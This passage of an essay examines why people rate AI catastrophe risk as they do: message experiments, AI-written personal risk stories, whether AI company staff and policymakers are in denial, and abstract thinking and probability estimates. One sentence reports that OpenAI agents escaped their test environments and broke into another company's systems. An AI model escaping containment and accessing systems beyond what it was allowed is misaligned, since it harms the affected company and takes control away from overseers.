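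Three messages are also too few to represent a theme. One of the mental health messages, about an AI therapist that made somebody doubt what was real, pulled down the theme's average. Without it, mental health would have scored about zero, meaning that people chose its messages as the best about as often as the worst. Different messages about extinction might have done better too.

#### What they inferred

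Trippenbach and colleagues attribute the ranking to closeness, arguing that extinction ranks low because people have no immediate personal stake in it. They add that people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and engage more with information about themselves. They acknowledge having no direct experimental evidence that these tendencies apply to AI.

Their own results only partly fit the explanation. Most people have more experience of inequality and poor mental health than of weapons of mass destruction, but the weapons scored higher. People without children ranked the messages about children second, so those messages can't have worked only by making people think of their own children. Jobs came first even though most workers are not worried about losing theirs. Perhaps people respond to harms that are easy to picture or already part of politics, whether or not they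 expect to suffer them.

A persuasive message about jobs would also probably not lead to political action, and the ranking would not reveal this. In Seismic's focus groups, people cared a great deal about jobs but rarely connected the danger to politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

The last step in the argument is that campaigns about everyday harms could lead to rules that also reduce the risk of catastrophe. Rules requiring safety tests and independent audits might do this, and the paper gives the example of rules adopted in response to suicides linked to chatbots. But lawmakers could just as easily settle for age limits on chatbots. Trippenbach and colleagues admit that this step depends on what campaigners and politicians do, and they have no data on it.

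They also wrote in 2025 that there was no strong evidence of growing public concern about extinction. That is now out of date for at least part of the American public. Between 2023 and 2026, the share of liberals who told YouGov they were concerned about AI ending humanity rose from 42% to 61%, while the figure for conservatives barely changed. Whatever caused the increase, the topic of extinction did not stop liberals from becoming more concerned.

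A better test would show each person a single message, or none, and then ask everyone to sign the same real petition. If the message about jobs still drew more signatures than the one about extinction, campaigners would have good reason to follow the advice.

### Headlines about extinction

Some critics fear that focusing on extinction distracts people from harms AI is already causing. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 participants, mostly Americans but including 1,500 Britons. Participants read five headlines with short introductions, all on one topic: AI as a threat to humanity, present harms such as bias, or AI's benefits. A control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that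 their tone would not vary with the topic.

In the third experiment, participants rated how capable AI was of causing each outcome, how likely the outcome was "within the next ten years" and how significant it would be if it happened. They considered catastrophic outcomes less likely than present harms but about equally significant. This suggests that AI catastrophe feels distant mostly because people think it is unlikely or far off, two judgments that the question about the next ten years combines.

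A catastrophe for humanity should matter far more than biased software, but participants rated significance on a scale from 1 to 10. Somebody who gives bias an 8 has only two points left to express how much worse a catastrophe would be. The scale may therefore explain the seemingly strange ratings, which Yudkowsky could cite as scope neglect.

Hoes and Gilardi conclude that people are much more concerned about immediate risks, and the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* repeats this in stronger terms. The three ratings do not quite support this conclusion, because none of them measured worry. People can worry more about an unlikely disaster than a likely nuisance, as many plane passengers do about a crash.

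Reading about catastrophe did raise ratings of AI's ability to cause one, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The effect on a ten-point scale was 0.31 points, but it was no longer significant after correcting for the number of tests.

There was no consistent sign that reading about catastrophe distracted people from immediate harms. In the second experiment, people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower out of ten, which just missed statistical significance after the same correction. In the larger third experiment, they rated it 0.11 points higher. A small distraction effect remains possible, but a campaigner who wants to talk about both jobs and extinction has little reason to fear that talking about extinction will distract people from jobs.

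These experiments show that a few headlines can make a catastrophe seem more possible. They provide less evidence about whether people then act. Participants in the first experiment could sign a petition for responsible AI development, but the published article focuses on the test of distraction and does not report how many signed.

### Simulating a risk in someone's own life

Climate researchers have had trouble testing whether closeness matters, because their messages barely changed how close climate change felt. In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) changed feelings of closeness much more by using AI-generated stories. Their two experiments were about science funding and satellite cybersecurity, not AI catastrophe.

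A participant fills in a form about her life. The As-If Machine uses her answers to write the opening of a story in which the risk has become real for her, and she continues the story for six or seven minutes. Whenever she pauses, the machine suggests a few words she can accept or ignore. In the first experiment, with 1,007 people, participants wrote about waiting 14 months to see a specialist because the government had cut grants for training scientists. In the second, with 894, they wrote about a day when a cyberattack had disabled satellites.

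One comparison group read an expert-written story on the same topic. Another used the same tool to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity. The table shows how much higher the As-If Machine group scored, in standard deviations.

| Outcome | Compared with | Science funding | Satellite cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felt closeness | Expert-written story | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| Felt closeness | Unrelated writing | 0.80 | 0.90 |
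| Policy attitudes | Expert-written story | 0.16 | 0.54 |
| Policy attitudes | Unrelated writing | 0.10 (not significant) | 0.67 |

The effects on closeness are several times larger than in most of the climate experiments and nearly the same for both topics, but the effects on attitudes differ between the topics. An increase in closeness of 0.80 hardly changed what people thought about science funding, while an increase of 0.90 went with a large change in what they thought about satellites.

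If closeness were what changed people's minds, it should be possible to predict the change. For science funding, people who felt one standard deviation closer had attitudes 0.41 standard deviations more favourable. If closeness caused all of that, the As-If Machine should have shifted attitudes by

0.80 × 0.41 = 0.33

compared with unrelated writing. The actual shift was 0.10, with a 95% interval from −0.05 to 0.24. Either the correlation exaggerates what closeness does, or something else about the stories pushed people the other way. A few participants did say that they had become absorbed in their own medical troubles and stopped thinking about funding.

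The opposite happened for satellites. Each standard deviation of closeness went with attitudes 0.62 higher, so the advantage over the expert-written story should have been 0.38 × 0.62 = 0.24, but it was 0.54. Participants may also have learned something about the risk, since many said they had not realised how much they relied on satellites, for example to pay by card. That information could reasonably change someone's mind whether or not the risk felt closer.

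Ashkinaze and colleagues think the results differed between the topics because people had already made up their minds about science funding. It had received about 30 times as much news coverage as satellites, and political ideology explained 3.9% of the variation in attitudes towards it, compared with 0.7% for satellites. People who knew little about science funding also changed their views more. The explanation is reasonable, but the experiments did not vary how settled people's opinions were, and the two studies measured attitudes with different questions.

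If they are right, the effect of a similar story about AI catastrophe would depend on how settled opinion has become. In 2023, liberals and conservatives were almost equally likely to be concerned about AI ending humanity, but by 2026 they were 17 points apart. The topic seems to be moving from the satellite case towards the science-funding case, but liberals' concern changed by 19 points in those three years, so many people were still open to persuasion.

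Believability could be a bigger obstacle. Among participants who made a substantive complaint about the satellite stories, 37% found them implausible, and one called the scenario "a bit too doomsday to be believable". Yet the satellite stories changed attitudes more than the funding stories did, so a story can persuade people on average even when some find it far-fetched.

Participants answered all the questions immediately after the writing task. Those in the satellite experiment reported stronger intentions to vote against politicians who would cut cybersecurity funding, but nobody checked whether the intentions lasted. Feeling close to a risk is also not evidence that the risk is real, and Ashkinaze and colleagues warn that the same tool could make an invented danger feel personal.

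Extinction also presents a problem that satellites do not, because The As-If Machine lets people imagine living through an event and its consequences, and no one would live through extinction. A story about AI catastrophe would have to take place in the weeks or years before extinction, and people might respond more to its job losses or blackouts than to the extinction at the end.

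## Is there socially organized denial of AI risk?

Nobody has shown that there is socially organized denial of AI risk. Some people building advanced AI say publicly that it could kill everyone but keep building it, so their conduct may not match their beliefs. But they discuss the danger openly, and their usual reason for continuing, that someone less careful would take their place, could be true. There is less evidence about everyday users and policymakers. Many people who aren't worried about AI catastrophe have come to a different conclusion about how likely it is.

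### Four conditions

Norgaard has also applied the idea outside climate change. In 2013, Norgaard and the sociologist Barbara Sutton published a study of how people in Argentina and the United States avoid knowing about human rights violations by the state. To extend the idea to AI, a researcher would have to show four things about a group.

- Acceptance: its members believe that AI could cause a catastrophe. Otherwise they have nothing to look away from.
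- Benefit: they gain from the activity that creates the risk, which gives them a motive for looking away.
- Avoidance: they keep the subject out of conversations and decisions where it would be relevant.
- A neutralising story: they share an account of the situation that makes it easier to carry on.

Avoidance separates denial from other kinds of inaction. A company whose staff discuss the danger at length and then vote to continue may be reckless, but it is hard to say they are in denial. A neutralising story can also be true, and a group that has checked its story and found it sound isn't in denial for believing it.

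| | AI company staff | Everyday users | Policymakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptance | Strong for some, weak for others | Most Americans say they are concerned | Some say so openly |
| Benefit | Pay, shares and interesting work | Convenience | Tax revenue, investment and a lead over rivals |
| Avoidance | Not in public; unknown in meetings | Unknown | Not at the United Nations; unknown elsewhere |
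| Neutralising story | "Someone worse would build it" | No study has looked for one | "China would get there first" |

### What nuclear weapons scientists believed

*Nuclear Rites* (1996), by the anthropologist Hugh Gusterson, is the closest thing to Norgaard's fieldwork among people who build a dangerous technology. It describes the bomb designers at the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, which designed the neutron bomb. Gusterson had been an anti-nuclear activist until he debated a Livermore scientist at a local high school and was impressed by the man's conviction that his work was honourable. He moved to Livermore in 1987.

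He stayed for at least two years. In a 2008 interview with the anti-nuclear campaigner Helen Caldicott, Gusterson said that he had lived in three houses, gone to church every Sunday, and joined the laboratory's singles' group and its basketball and baseball teams. He had expected to meet conservatives who feared a communist takeover, but he met Democrats as well as Republicans, including some who had protested against the Vietnam War. About three-quarters of the people he interviewed were active Christians.

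MIT News' *Anthropologist explores weapons-science culture* reports another surprise, that the scientists did not fear the weapons they made. They were convinced nobody would ever use them. One told Gusterson he could never work on conventional weapons because that would be immoral.

MIT Technology Review's *Inside the Bomb Factory* (1997), a review of the book, explains how the laboratory's routines supported this confidence. Each nuclear test was a huge technical challenge, and overcoming it strengthened the scientists' shared assumption that competent people could control nuclear weapons. They extended this confidence to deterrence, the policy of preventing war by threatening retaliation. That was a leap, because testing whether a bomb works doesn't show whether a frightened president would use it.

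Their vocabulary helped too. They called the bomb in a test a "device" and said a nuclear blast "carbonized" people instead of burning them. Most of those Gusterson interviewed mentioned the effects on human beings only in passing. Secrecy rules also kept the work out of family life, and one wife learned what her husband's project was only when she sat in on his interview for the book.

So the scientists benefited from the work, had a story that neutralised the danger and rarely thought about what the weapons would do. But most of them do not meet the condition of acceptance, because they knew that a nuclear war would be terrible and thought their work made one less likely.

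Robert Lifton, the psychiatrist whose work inspired Norgaard's "double reality", has called the belief that nobody will use nuclear weapons a form of denial. *The genocidal mentality*, which he co-wrote, describes "nuclear numbing", a conditioning that leads people to see the possibility of nuclear war as natural. But whether "denial" is the right word depends on whether deterrence works, because if it does, the scientists were roughly correct.

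Gusterson's own account does not depend on whether nuclear deterrence was a wise policy. In a passage that the Los Alamos Study Group reproduces, he writes that the laboratory shapes its employees' fears and joys and turns them "to the service of nuclear deterrence". The *Technology Review* critic complained that Gusterson avoided judging who was right. That is a fair complaint about a book on weapons of mass destruction, but avoiding that judgment let him describe the culture without first assuming that its members were deceiving themselves.

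He also quotes critics who said that staff at the weapons laboratories hardly thought about ethics. One of them, Debra Rosenthal, said that among scientists at Los Alamos and Sandia, the ethics of their work was "never a topic of conversation". This cannot be true of everyone, since the man who refused to make conventional weapons had plainly thought about ethics.

### What AI company staff say

No published study has tested whether AI company staff are in denial about catastrophe. The closest study is an ethnography by Ahmed and colleagues (2024), which *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) summarizes. They observed the AI safety community's forums, forecasting platforms and prize competitions, and found close-knit networks, shared jargon and a risk that members would come to think alike. But they studied how this community, which talks about AI risk all the time,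 gained influence, not whether people who build AI avoid the subject.

Surveys show that experts vary in how much they accept AI risk. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, 77% of experts agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. If everyone answered both questions, at least 20% agreed with both statements. These views are consistent, because a person can think a risk deserves attention and still think that others exaggerate it. Safety researchers mostly rejected the claim that the risks are overstated, averaging 1.57 on a scale where higher scores mean more agreement. The two other groups of experts averaged 3.27 and 3.57.

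Several insiders spoke publicly in autumn 2026. Jacob Coxon, who had worked on training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned on 8 September. He wrote that the companies were "gambling with our lives". *They're 'playing with our lives'* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reports his warning that the people building AI sincerely think it might kill everyone before the decade ends.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (research on making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend), replied the next day that Coxon was correct. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%, and he kept his job after saying so. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he also said Anthropic did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence (AI far more capable than people).

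About two weeks after leaving, Joe Benton wrote in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026) that many of his former colleagues are "terrified" by the risks of what they are building. On the condition of acceptance, these AI researchers are closer to the worried residents of Bygdaby than to Gusterson's weapons scientists, who thought their work was safe.

In October, David Robinson left OpenAI and criticized it in *The Atlantic*. He had overseen the safety reports for 12 launches. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) reports his complaint that rushing from one launch to the next left too little room for care. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes him saying that OpenAI's trial-and-error approach "guarantees periodic failures", and that these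 failures grow as systems become more capable. OpenAI replied that it continues to improve its safety measures.

*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in September that the industry must improve its most advanced systems more slowly, and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed.

### Does open talk rule out denial?

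These statements are strong evidence against a general silence. Norgaard heard nobody raise global warming at Bygdaby's strategy meetings, whereas Hubinger published a numerical estimate of the risk of human extinction.

Public posts and resignations are weaker evidence about what happens inside the companies. People in Bygdaby could mention climate change in small talk and still leave it off the agenda. An engineer could likewise post about extinction in the evening and not mention it the next morning, when her team decides whether a test result is good enough for a release. We also can't learn what is typical from the people who resign or post, because those who leave are probably more troubled than those who stay, and their descriptions of former colleagues are second-hand.

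OpenAI had formal occasions for discussing danger, since Robinson's job was to oversee safety reports. His complaint is about haste, and a hurried team can neglect a risk without avoiding the subject. Rosenbacke and colleagues describe a similarly ambiguous incident, in which OpenAI's agents escaped from their test environments between May and July 2026 and broke into parts of another company's systems. Engineers saw some of the unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July. They may have learned not to notice such things, or just failed to connect a few odd log entries.

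Better evidence could come from a reform that Rosenbacke and colleagues propose for other reasons. They want companies to record, before each important decision, who challenged it and what the challenger said. If staff who privately expected catastrophe almost never raised it in these records, their silence would be comparable to the absence of climate change from Bygdaby's meetings. But they might also stay quiet because they feared for their careers.

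That fear would have some basis. OpenAI parted with three safety researchers around the time Robinson left. 爱范儿's *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026), a Chinese report on Robinson's departure, quotes a statement in which the company said the researchers had mishandled sensitive information. Joshua Achiam, formerly OpenAI's chief futurist, responded that the kind of information mattered. If such dismissals do make staff more cautious, the resulting silence is imposed by an employer, which distinguishes it from socially organized denial, which needs no enforcement.

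### Believing in the risk and staying

People can talk openly about AI risk and still not act on what they believe, and their openness may make that gap easier to see. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, Yoshua Bengio (2026), whose research helped create modern AI, writes that the heads of the big AI companies often speak about the danger but do not act like leaders who truly believe they have a choice. He asks staff who put safety first to leave.

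He quotes Coxon's description of "almost resignation" among colleagues, who had accepted that the race was happening and decided to keep their heads down and do their own work as safely as they could. This sounds like Cohen's implicatory denial, particularly the phrase "What can an ordinary person do?" But Cohen counted such phrases as rationalization only if the speaker knew what would help and could do it without risk. A researcher can quit, but it is much less certain that quitting would help, because her employer could replace her within weeks.

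The size of the stakes does not settle what she should do either. Suppose that Hubinger's work lowers the chance of extinction by just one hundredth of a percentage point. With eight billion people alive, that would save

0.0001 × 8,000,000,000 = 800,000 lives

on average, which is a very good reason to stay. If his presence instead raises the chance by the same amount, for example by making Anthropic look safer than it is, it costs 800,000 lives and he should leave tomorrow. Someone who believes the risk is above 10% could do either with a clear conscience, depending on a tiny effect that nobody can measure.

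The companies have also changed their conduct at times. Newsradio 600 KOGO's *OpenAI Safety Worker Alleges Company's Culture Is Broken* (2026) reports that OpenAI delayed the release of a model over safety concerns. One delay is compatible with Robinson's criticism, but it would be odd for a company that had stopped thinking about the danger.

Money gives staff a motive for self-deception, but it is weak evidence about any one person's motives. Benton points out that Hubinger was working on these problems for years before there was money in language models. People who quit face suspicion too. According to 爱范儿, some internet users wanted anyone who leaves an AI company for reasons of conscience to disclose how many shares they had kept or sold, joking that people find their moral compass once they no longer need to work. If that is fair, both staying and leaving can be signs of self-interest,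 so neither is strong evidence for or against denial.

### If we don't build it, someone worse will

The story most likely to make the risk seem acceptable to AI company staff is that careful companies should build dangerous AI because others will build it anyway. Stanciuc reports Coxon's view that researchers see the hazards clearly but continue because they believe a competitor would move faster if they stopped. Benton describes colleagues who feel trapped because they think less conscientious people would replace them if they quit.

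An AI company can argue that stopping would hand the lead to less careful rivals. The Norwegian argument about oil has the same form: if Norway stopped producing it, coal, which is dirtier, would take its place. Norgaard would call both arguments claims to virtue.

A claim to virtue can still be a sound argument, and the case for careful AI developers is more likely to be sound than the case for cleaner oil production. Cleaner pumping hardly changes the total emissions from a barrel of oil. But much of the danger from AI may depend on how a company trains, tests and guards its systems, so a careful developer could make a large difference.

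An invented example shows what the argument depends on. Suppose that whoever builds superintelligence first determines whether there is a catastrophe, and that the risk is 10% if a careful company gets there first and 20% if a careless one does. If the careful company stays out, the risk is 20%. If it joins and has an even chance of winning, the risk is

0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 20% = 15%.

So joining helps, as long as it doesn't change anything else. But another strong competitor may speed up the race and leave everyone less time for safety work. If that raises both companies' risks by more than a third, the careful company makes things worse by joining. An increase of half, for example, would bring the total to 22.5%.

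The result also depends on how much more careful the company really is. If its own risk were 18% instead of 10%, joining would lower the total only to 19%, and an increase of just over 5% in both risks would cancel the benefit. The argument about Norwegian gas had a similar break-even point, but economists can estimate how much coal a gas plant replaces, whereas nobody knows how much a particular AI company speeds up the race.

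Some evidence supports the companies' case for staying in the race. Rosenbacke and colleagues, who criticize the current arrangements, accept that a company that paused alone could lose years of work and its place at the frontier without making the world safer. When Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators permanent, employee-level access, Altman committed OpenAI to do the same. A small company that had dropped out of the race would probably not have had that influence. Bengio grants that company staff have far more information and resources for bringing about change than the public does.

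Bengio rejects the argument anyway. He writes that each American company claims to be the only one that would deploy the technology morally, and that they obviously can't all be right. He adds that safety work is not slowing the race enough, partly because it sometimes conflicts with the companies' main goal of making the next model easier to ship. More broadly, he argues that no company or country is prepared to build such AI safely. That may be true, but it does not answer the argument, which requires only that some are better prepared than others. He also has an interest in where researchers work, since he founded LawZero, a non-profit that is trying to build safer AI and says it needs more people.

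Somebody who builds dangerous AI only because rivals will should welcome rules that bind the rivals too, so one way to tell whether the argument is an excuse is to see whether its supporters welcome such rules. Amodei and Altman's public support for a slower pace is consistent with sincerity. Benton notes that antitrust claims could be a real obstacle to companies agreeing to restrain themselves together. But Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate that Anthropic entered agreements for up to $517 billion of computing power in the eleven months to August 2026, and say it is preparing to list its shares. With that much money committed, a company might find reasons to keep going even after its rivals had agreed to stop.

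### Everyday users

Most Americans tell pollsters they are concerned that AI could threaten human survival, and many people find chatbots useful, so users may both accept the risk and benefit from the technology. There is no evidence on whether they also avoid the subject, the remaining condition for socially organized denial. A researcher would have to observe their ordinary conversations, as Norgaard did for climate change, and nobody appears to have done this.

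Deciding when AI catastrophe would be relevant to a conversation is also hard. At a school staff meeting about whether to pay for an AI system that writes worksheets, teachers might discuss cost, privacy and cheating but never mention extinction, even if several of them worry about it. That could be avoidance, but the school's subscription has almost no effect on whether AI causes a catastrophe, and it is linked to the danger less directly than driving a car is to global warming. A better place to look for denial would be a group that discusses AI policy, such as a trade union drafting its demands or a local party choosing its platform. If members who worry about catastrophe talked only about jobs there, their silence would need explaining, although they might just think that jobs are the issue on which they can win something.

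### Policymakers

Governments have more influence over the risk than users do, and more to gain from ignoring it. Rosenbacke and colleagues note that governments regulate companies they also depend on for some of their own operations and, in some cases, for investment and taxes.

Yet in September 2026 the danger was on the agenda of the United Nations Security Council. Bengio told the council that the companies admit their products pose catastrophic risks but say they are locked in a race (*Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*). Altman and Amodei also spoke. The subject was discussed openly, but a meeting called to discuss AI incidents is where officials would find it hardest to avoid. A researcher looking for avoidance should study decisions where the risk is relevant and inconvenient, such as a parliamentary debate on subsidies for data centres.

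Policymakers also have a neutralising story, that slowing down would let China take the lead. Amodei says that the perceived need to stay ahead of China limits how far democracies can slow down, and that the more ambitious global agreements are unlikely. In 1946 the United States offered to place nuclear weapons under international control, but the plan failed within a year, which Bengio blames on a race that neither side would leave first. In 1987, however, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to let each other's inspectors onto their missile sites. The story about China may be true for now, but a government that hasn't tried to negotiate hasn't tested it.

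### Low concern may be disagreement

Climate researchers can call it denial when somebody rejects global warming, because global warming is an established finding. Nobody has established whether AI will cause a catastrophe, so calling an unworried person a denier assumes the answer to a question still in dispute.

*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) examines what this dispute is about. The researchers used AI models to extract arguments from episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast released between April 2018 and March 2026. Many prominent AI researchers and executives appear on the podcast. On existential risk, the models found 87 optimistic conclusions and 106 pessimistic ones. The researchers compared the optimistic and pessimistic arguments and looked for root disagreements, those that would remain even if the speakers settled everything else.

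| What the speakers disagreed about | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|
| What causes what | 40.1% |
| What will happen | 25.7% |
| What is true now | 19.0% |
| What is good or bad | 11.1% |

The AI researcher Yann LeCun argued that AI will improve gradually and that people will develop countermeasures as it does. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argued that permanent control of AI is impossible and that humanity would not get a second chance. They agreed about the current state of the technology, and both treated extinction as unacceptable. LeCun's optimism is therefore a forecast that could be wrong, but it need not involve denial.

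The study is limited because one podcast host chose the guests, and because Koçak and colleagues analysed the reasons people gave in public, which may not be the reasons that convinced them. Two human reviewers checked the extraction of 200 arguments and had no reservations about 196, but this check did not cover how the models classified the disagreements.

People can sincerely believe a forecast that is also convenient for them. Bengio says he used to play down colleagues' warnings because he could not face the idea that his life's work might do harm. He told himself that any catastrophic risk was remote and that others would fix it in time, so his denial may have produced a sense of distance. This is one person's memory of his motives, recalled years later and after he had changed his mind. Researchers whose income and reputation depend on warning about AI also have reasons to find the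 warnings convincing.

The problem of disputed facts is smaller for people who already accept the risk. Implicatory denial concerns what a person does with her *own* belief, so we can ask whether Hubinger's conduct fits his estimate without knowing whether the estimate is right. But people who share his estimate disagree about what follows from it. Coxon left the industry, Benton moved to an organization that evaluates AI companies, and Hubinger stayed to work on the problem. The facts of climate change have a much clearer implication, which is that the world should burn less coal, oil and gas.

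Believing that the risk is low cannot by itself show denial. The evidence would have to come from how people reached that opinion and how they protect it. An engineer who has read the main arguments for catastrophe and can explain where she thinks they fail is disagreeing. If her colleague holds the same opinion but leaves the room whenever the subject comes up, "denial" would describe him better, even if he turned out to be right about the risk.

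## Does distance or denial lower the probabilities people state?

Distance or denial could lower the probabilities people state, but a low number is not evidence that either did. People who reject the evidence for a danger will call it unlikely. The denial that Norgaard described need not affect the number, because people who accept the evidence but avoid thinking about it may still call the danger quite likely. A few experiments suggest that people give lower estimates when they think abstractly than when they think concretely, but distance does little to make people think more abstractly.

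### What each account predicts

Suppose a pollster asks two colleagues how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe before 2100. Dana says 0.1%. Piotr says 10% and adds that he never thinks about it.

Piotr fits socially organized denial better than Dana does, although Dana sounds more like somebody in denial. Even a one-in-a-thousand chance of a disaster that size is serious, but it is easy to see why Dana doesn't talk about it. Piotr accepts a much greater danger, yet it plays no part in his life, which looks like implicatory denial. If his friends would give similar numbers and would all find the subject awkward at dinner, the denial is socially organized too.

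| Explanation | Stated probability | What else we should see |
|---|---|---|
| Literal denial | Low | The person dismisses evidence that would raise it |
| Interpretive denial | Depends on the wording | The person agrees that AI may escape control but calls that a technical fault |
| Implicatory denial | Unchanged | The person rarely thinks about it, discusses it or plans for it |
| Distance in time | Low for early deadlines | The number rises for later deadlines |
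| Abstract thinking | Lower | The number rises when the person pictures details |
| Considered disagreement | Low | The person can give reasons and responds to evidence |

These explanations can overlap. Bengio's reluctance to face the warnings, for example, may have lowered his own estimate of the risk. Social pressure could also change the number people state without changing what they believe. A teacher who privately puts the risk at 10% might tell a pollster 2% to avoid sounding like a crank.

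Piotr's answer also has other explanations. He may think he can do nothing, or he may be repeating a podcast's figure that never felt real to him. Vrablicz (2021), in *What are the Odds?*, describes an experiment by Windschitl and Weber in which people read that the chance of rain was 5% in either London or Madrid. They felt that rain was more likely in London, although the number was the same. Piotr could likewise say 10% while his gut feeling is closer to 1%. If he acts on the feeling, distance explains his behaviour better than denial does.

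### The circular part of the distance account

It is circular to say that people call AI catastrophe unlikely because it feels hypothetically distant, since an event's hypothetical distance is how unlikely it seems. *Seeing the Forest When Entry Is Unlikely* (Wakslak, Trope and colleagues, 2006) treats probability as a form of psychological distance, and in the version of the theory that Wakslak (2012) sets out, a less likely event is more distant by definition.

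A survey can make a circular argument look like an empirical finding. If researchers ask people whether AI catastrophe is "only hypothetical" and then ask for its probability, the answers will correlate strongly because the two questions are nearly the same.

Distance in time or place avoids this circularity, because when or where something would happen is a different question from whether it will. Vrablicz reports that participants in Wakslak's 2012 research expected unlikely events to happen later and further away than likely ones. If the link also runs the other way, picturing an AI catastrophe in 2090 might lead people to give it a lower chance of ever happening.

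An experiment on health risks by Chandran and Menon comes close to testing whether distance lowers the probabilities people state. *Thinking Concretely Increases the Perceived Likelihood of Risks* (Lermer, Streicher and colleagues, 2016) cites their finding that a risk seemed both nearer and more probable when the description used "every day" instead of "every year". But readers could reasonably infer that a daily event is more common than a yearly one, so the wording may have changed what they believed about the risk as well as how distant it felt.

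People who state the same probability can also differ in how distant the event feels. Maglio and Polman found that an event felt closer when its probability had risen from 20% to 30% than when it had fallen from 40% to 30%. Nobody had replicated this when Vrablicz wrote her thesis. If the finding holds, and two people both give AI catastrophe a 10% chance, it may feel closer to the one who used to say 2% than to the one who used to say 30%.

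### Abstract thinking and lower estimates

Abstraction also lets the theory explain low probability estimates without circular reasoning. Wakslak and Trope (2009), in *The Effect of Construal Level on Subjective Probability Estimates*, led people to think either abstractly or concretely, then asked them to judge the likelihood of various events, such as a man finding a credit-card offer in his mail. The people thinking abstractly gave lower estimates, even when the task used to prompt abstract thinking was unrelated to the events.

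Wakslak and Trope argue that because people usually think about unlikely events abstractly, abstract thinking becomes a cue that an event is unlikely.

Lermer and colleagues tested the same idea on causes of death. In their first study, some participants named a broader category for each of 30 items (such as "plant" for "flower"), others named a specific example ("rose"), and a control group did neither. Everyone then estimated 12 risks, including the chances that a person in Germany would die of flu, a fall or cancer within a year. The answers ran in tenfold steps from 1 in 1 to 1 in 100 million, so the researchers averaged their logarithms. The table shows those averages converted back into odds.

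| Participants | Abstract task | No task | Concrete task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 93 students and alumni, judging another person's risk | 1 in 17,000 | 1 in 15,000 | 1 in 3,500 |
| 115 students and alumni, judging their own risk | 1 in 83,000 | 1 in 35,000 | 1 in 17,000 |

In the first study, the concrete group's typical estimate was about five times the abstract group's. But the abstract group was almost level with the control group, so concrete thinking seems to have raised the estimates and abstract thinking did not lower them. (People may think about causes of death fairly abstractly to begin with, in which case the abstract task had little to change.)

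The second study found a similar gap between the abstract and concrete groups, but the answers varied more, and the overall difference among the three groups was not statistically significant (p = 0.11).

The third study tested 85 professional risk managers at a reinsurance company. Both tasks raised their estimates above the control group's, including the task that was supposed to lower them. Lermer and colleagues suggest that the odd task puzzled the managers and made them think more carefully about specifics. This may be right, but they proposed it after seeing the result.

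The answers are also a reason for caution about small stated probabilities in general. In the first study, the abstract group's typical estimate of the chance of dying within a year was about 1 in 12,000 from any cause and about 1 in 2,300 from a heart attack. The first chance can't be lower than the second, because deaths from any cause include deaths from heart attacks. The official figure for any cause was 1 in 96. In the second study, all three groups made the same mistake on average. Someone who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at "one in a million" may just be bad at using the scale.

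The abstract group's lower estimates were more accurate for rare causes of death, which participants tended to overestimate, and less accurate for common causes, which they tended to underestimate. A detailed story about AI catastrophe could therefore make people's estimates more or less accurate, depending on how likely the catastrophe is, and there are no official statistics on that.

### Replications that tested the reverse

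In the failed replications on likelihood, researchers told people that an event was likely or unlikely, then measured how abstractly they thought about it. Wakslak and Trope tested the effect in the opposite direction.

The original evidence for that direction was thin. Vrablicz points out that only eight of the 310 effects in the 2015 meta-analysis concerned likelihood, and that seven of the eight came from the 2006 paper by Wakslak and colleagues. That paper's seven studies averaged 43 participants. Vrablicz failed to reproduce the first of them, and the 2020 replication and the test in 78 laboratories also found no clear effect. However, Grinfeld, Wakslak and colleagues, in *Construing hypotheticals*, report six preregistered studies with 1,605 participants, who preferred more abstract descriptions for more hypothetical actions.

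Wakslak and Trope's finding could still be right even if the failed tests are correct. Telling people that a flood is unlikely may not change how they picture it, but picturing water coming under the door may still make a flood seem more likely to them. The failed tests undermine Wakslak and Trope's explanation, though, because if people don't think more abstractly about unlikely events, it is unclear why thinking abstractly should make an event seem unlikely.

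A simpler explanation is that details make an event easier to imagine. Vrablicz describes a 1985 experiment by Sherman and colleagues in which some people read that a disease caused muscle aches and severe headaches, and others read about vaguer symptoms such as a malfunctioning nervous system. Those who read about the aches thought they were more likely to catch it.

Ease of imagining does not explain why a word game about flowers would change estimates of unrelated events. The claim that it does needs a large direct replication. Lermer and colleagues acknowledge that researchers dispute whether such priming effects replicate, and 19 of the 20 studies in the *Empirical Audit of Construal Level Theory* failed.

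Even if the claim holds, distance would have little effect on stated probabilities through abstraction. Suppose that the fivefold difference in the first study on causes of death (0.69 on the logarithmic scale) is real, and that the word task shifted abstraction by 1.42 standard deviations, as direct instructions did in the pretest by Calderon and colleagues. Their adjusted effect of time on abstraction was 0.12, which would lower the logarithm of an estimate by

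0.12 / 1.42 × 0.69 = 0.06.

That would turn a stated probability of 10% into about 9%. The word task may well have been weaker than a direct instruction, in which case each unit of abstraction has a larger effect. If it was only a third as strong, 10% would become about 7%. Neither drop comes close to explaining why one person says 10% and another says 0.1%.

### A late date can look like a low probability

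People who expect the danger to come late can also state a low number when a pollster asks about the next ten years.

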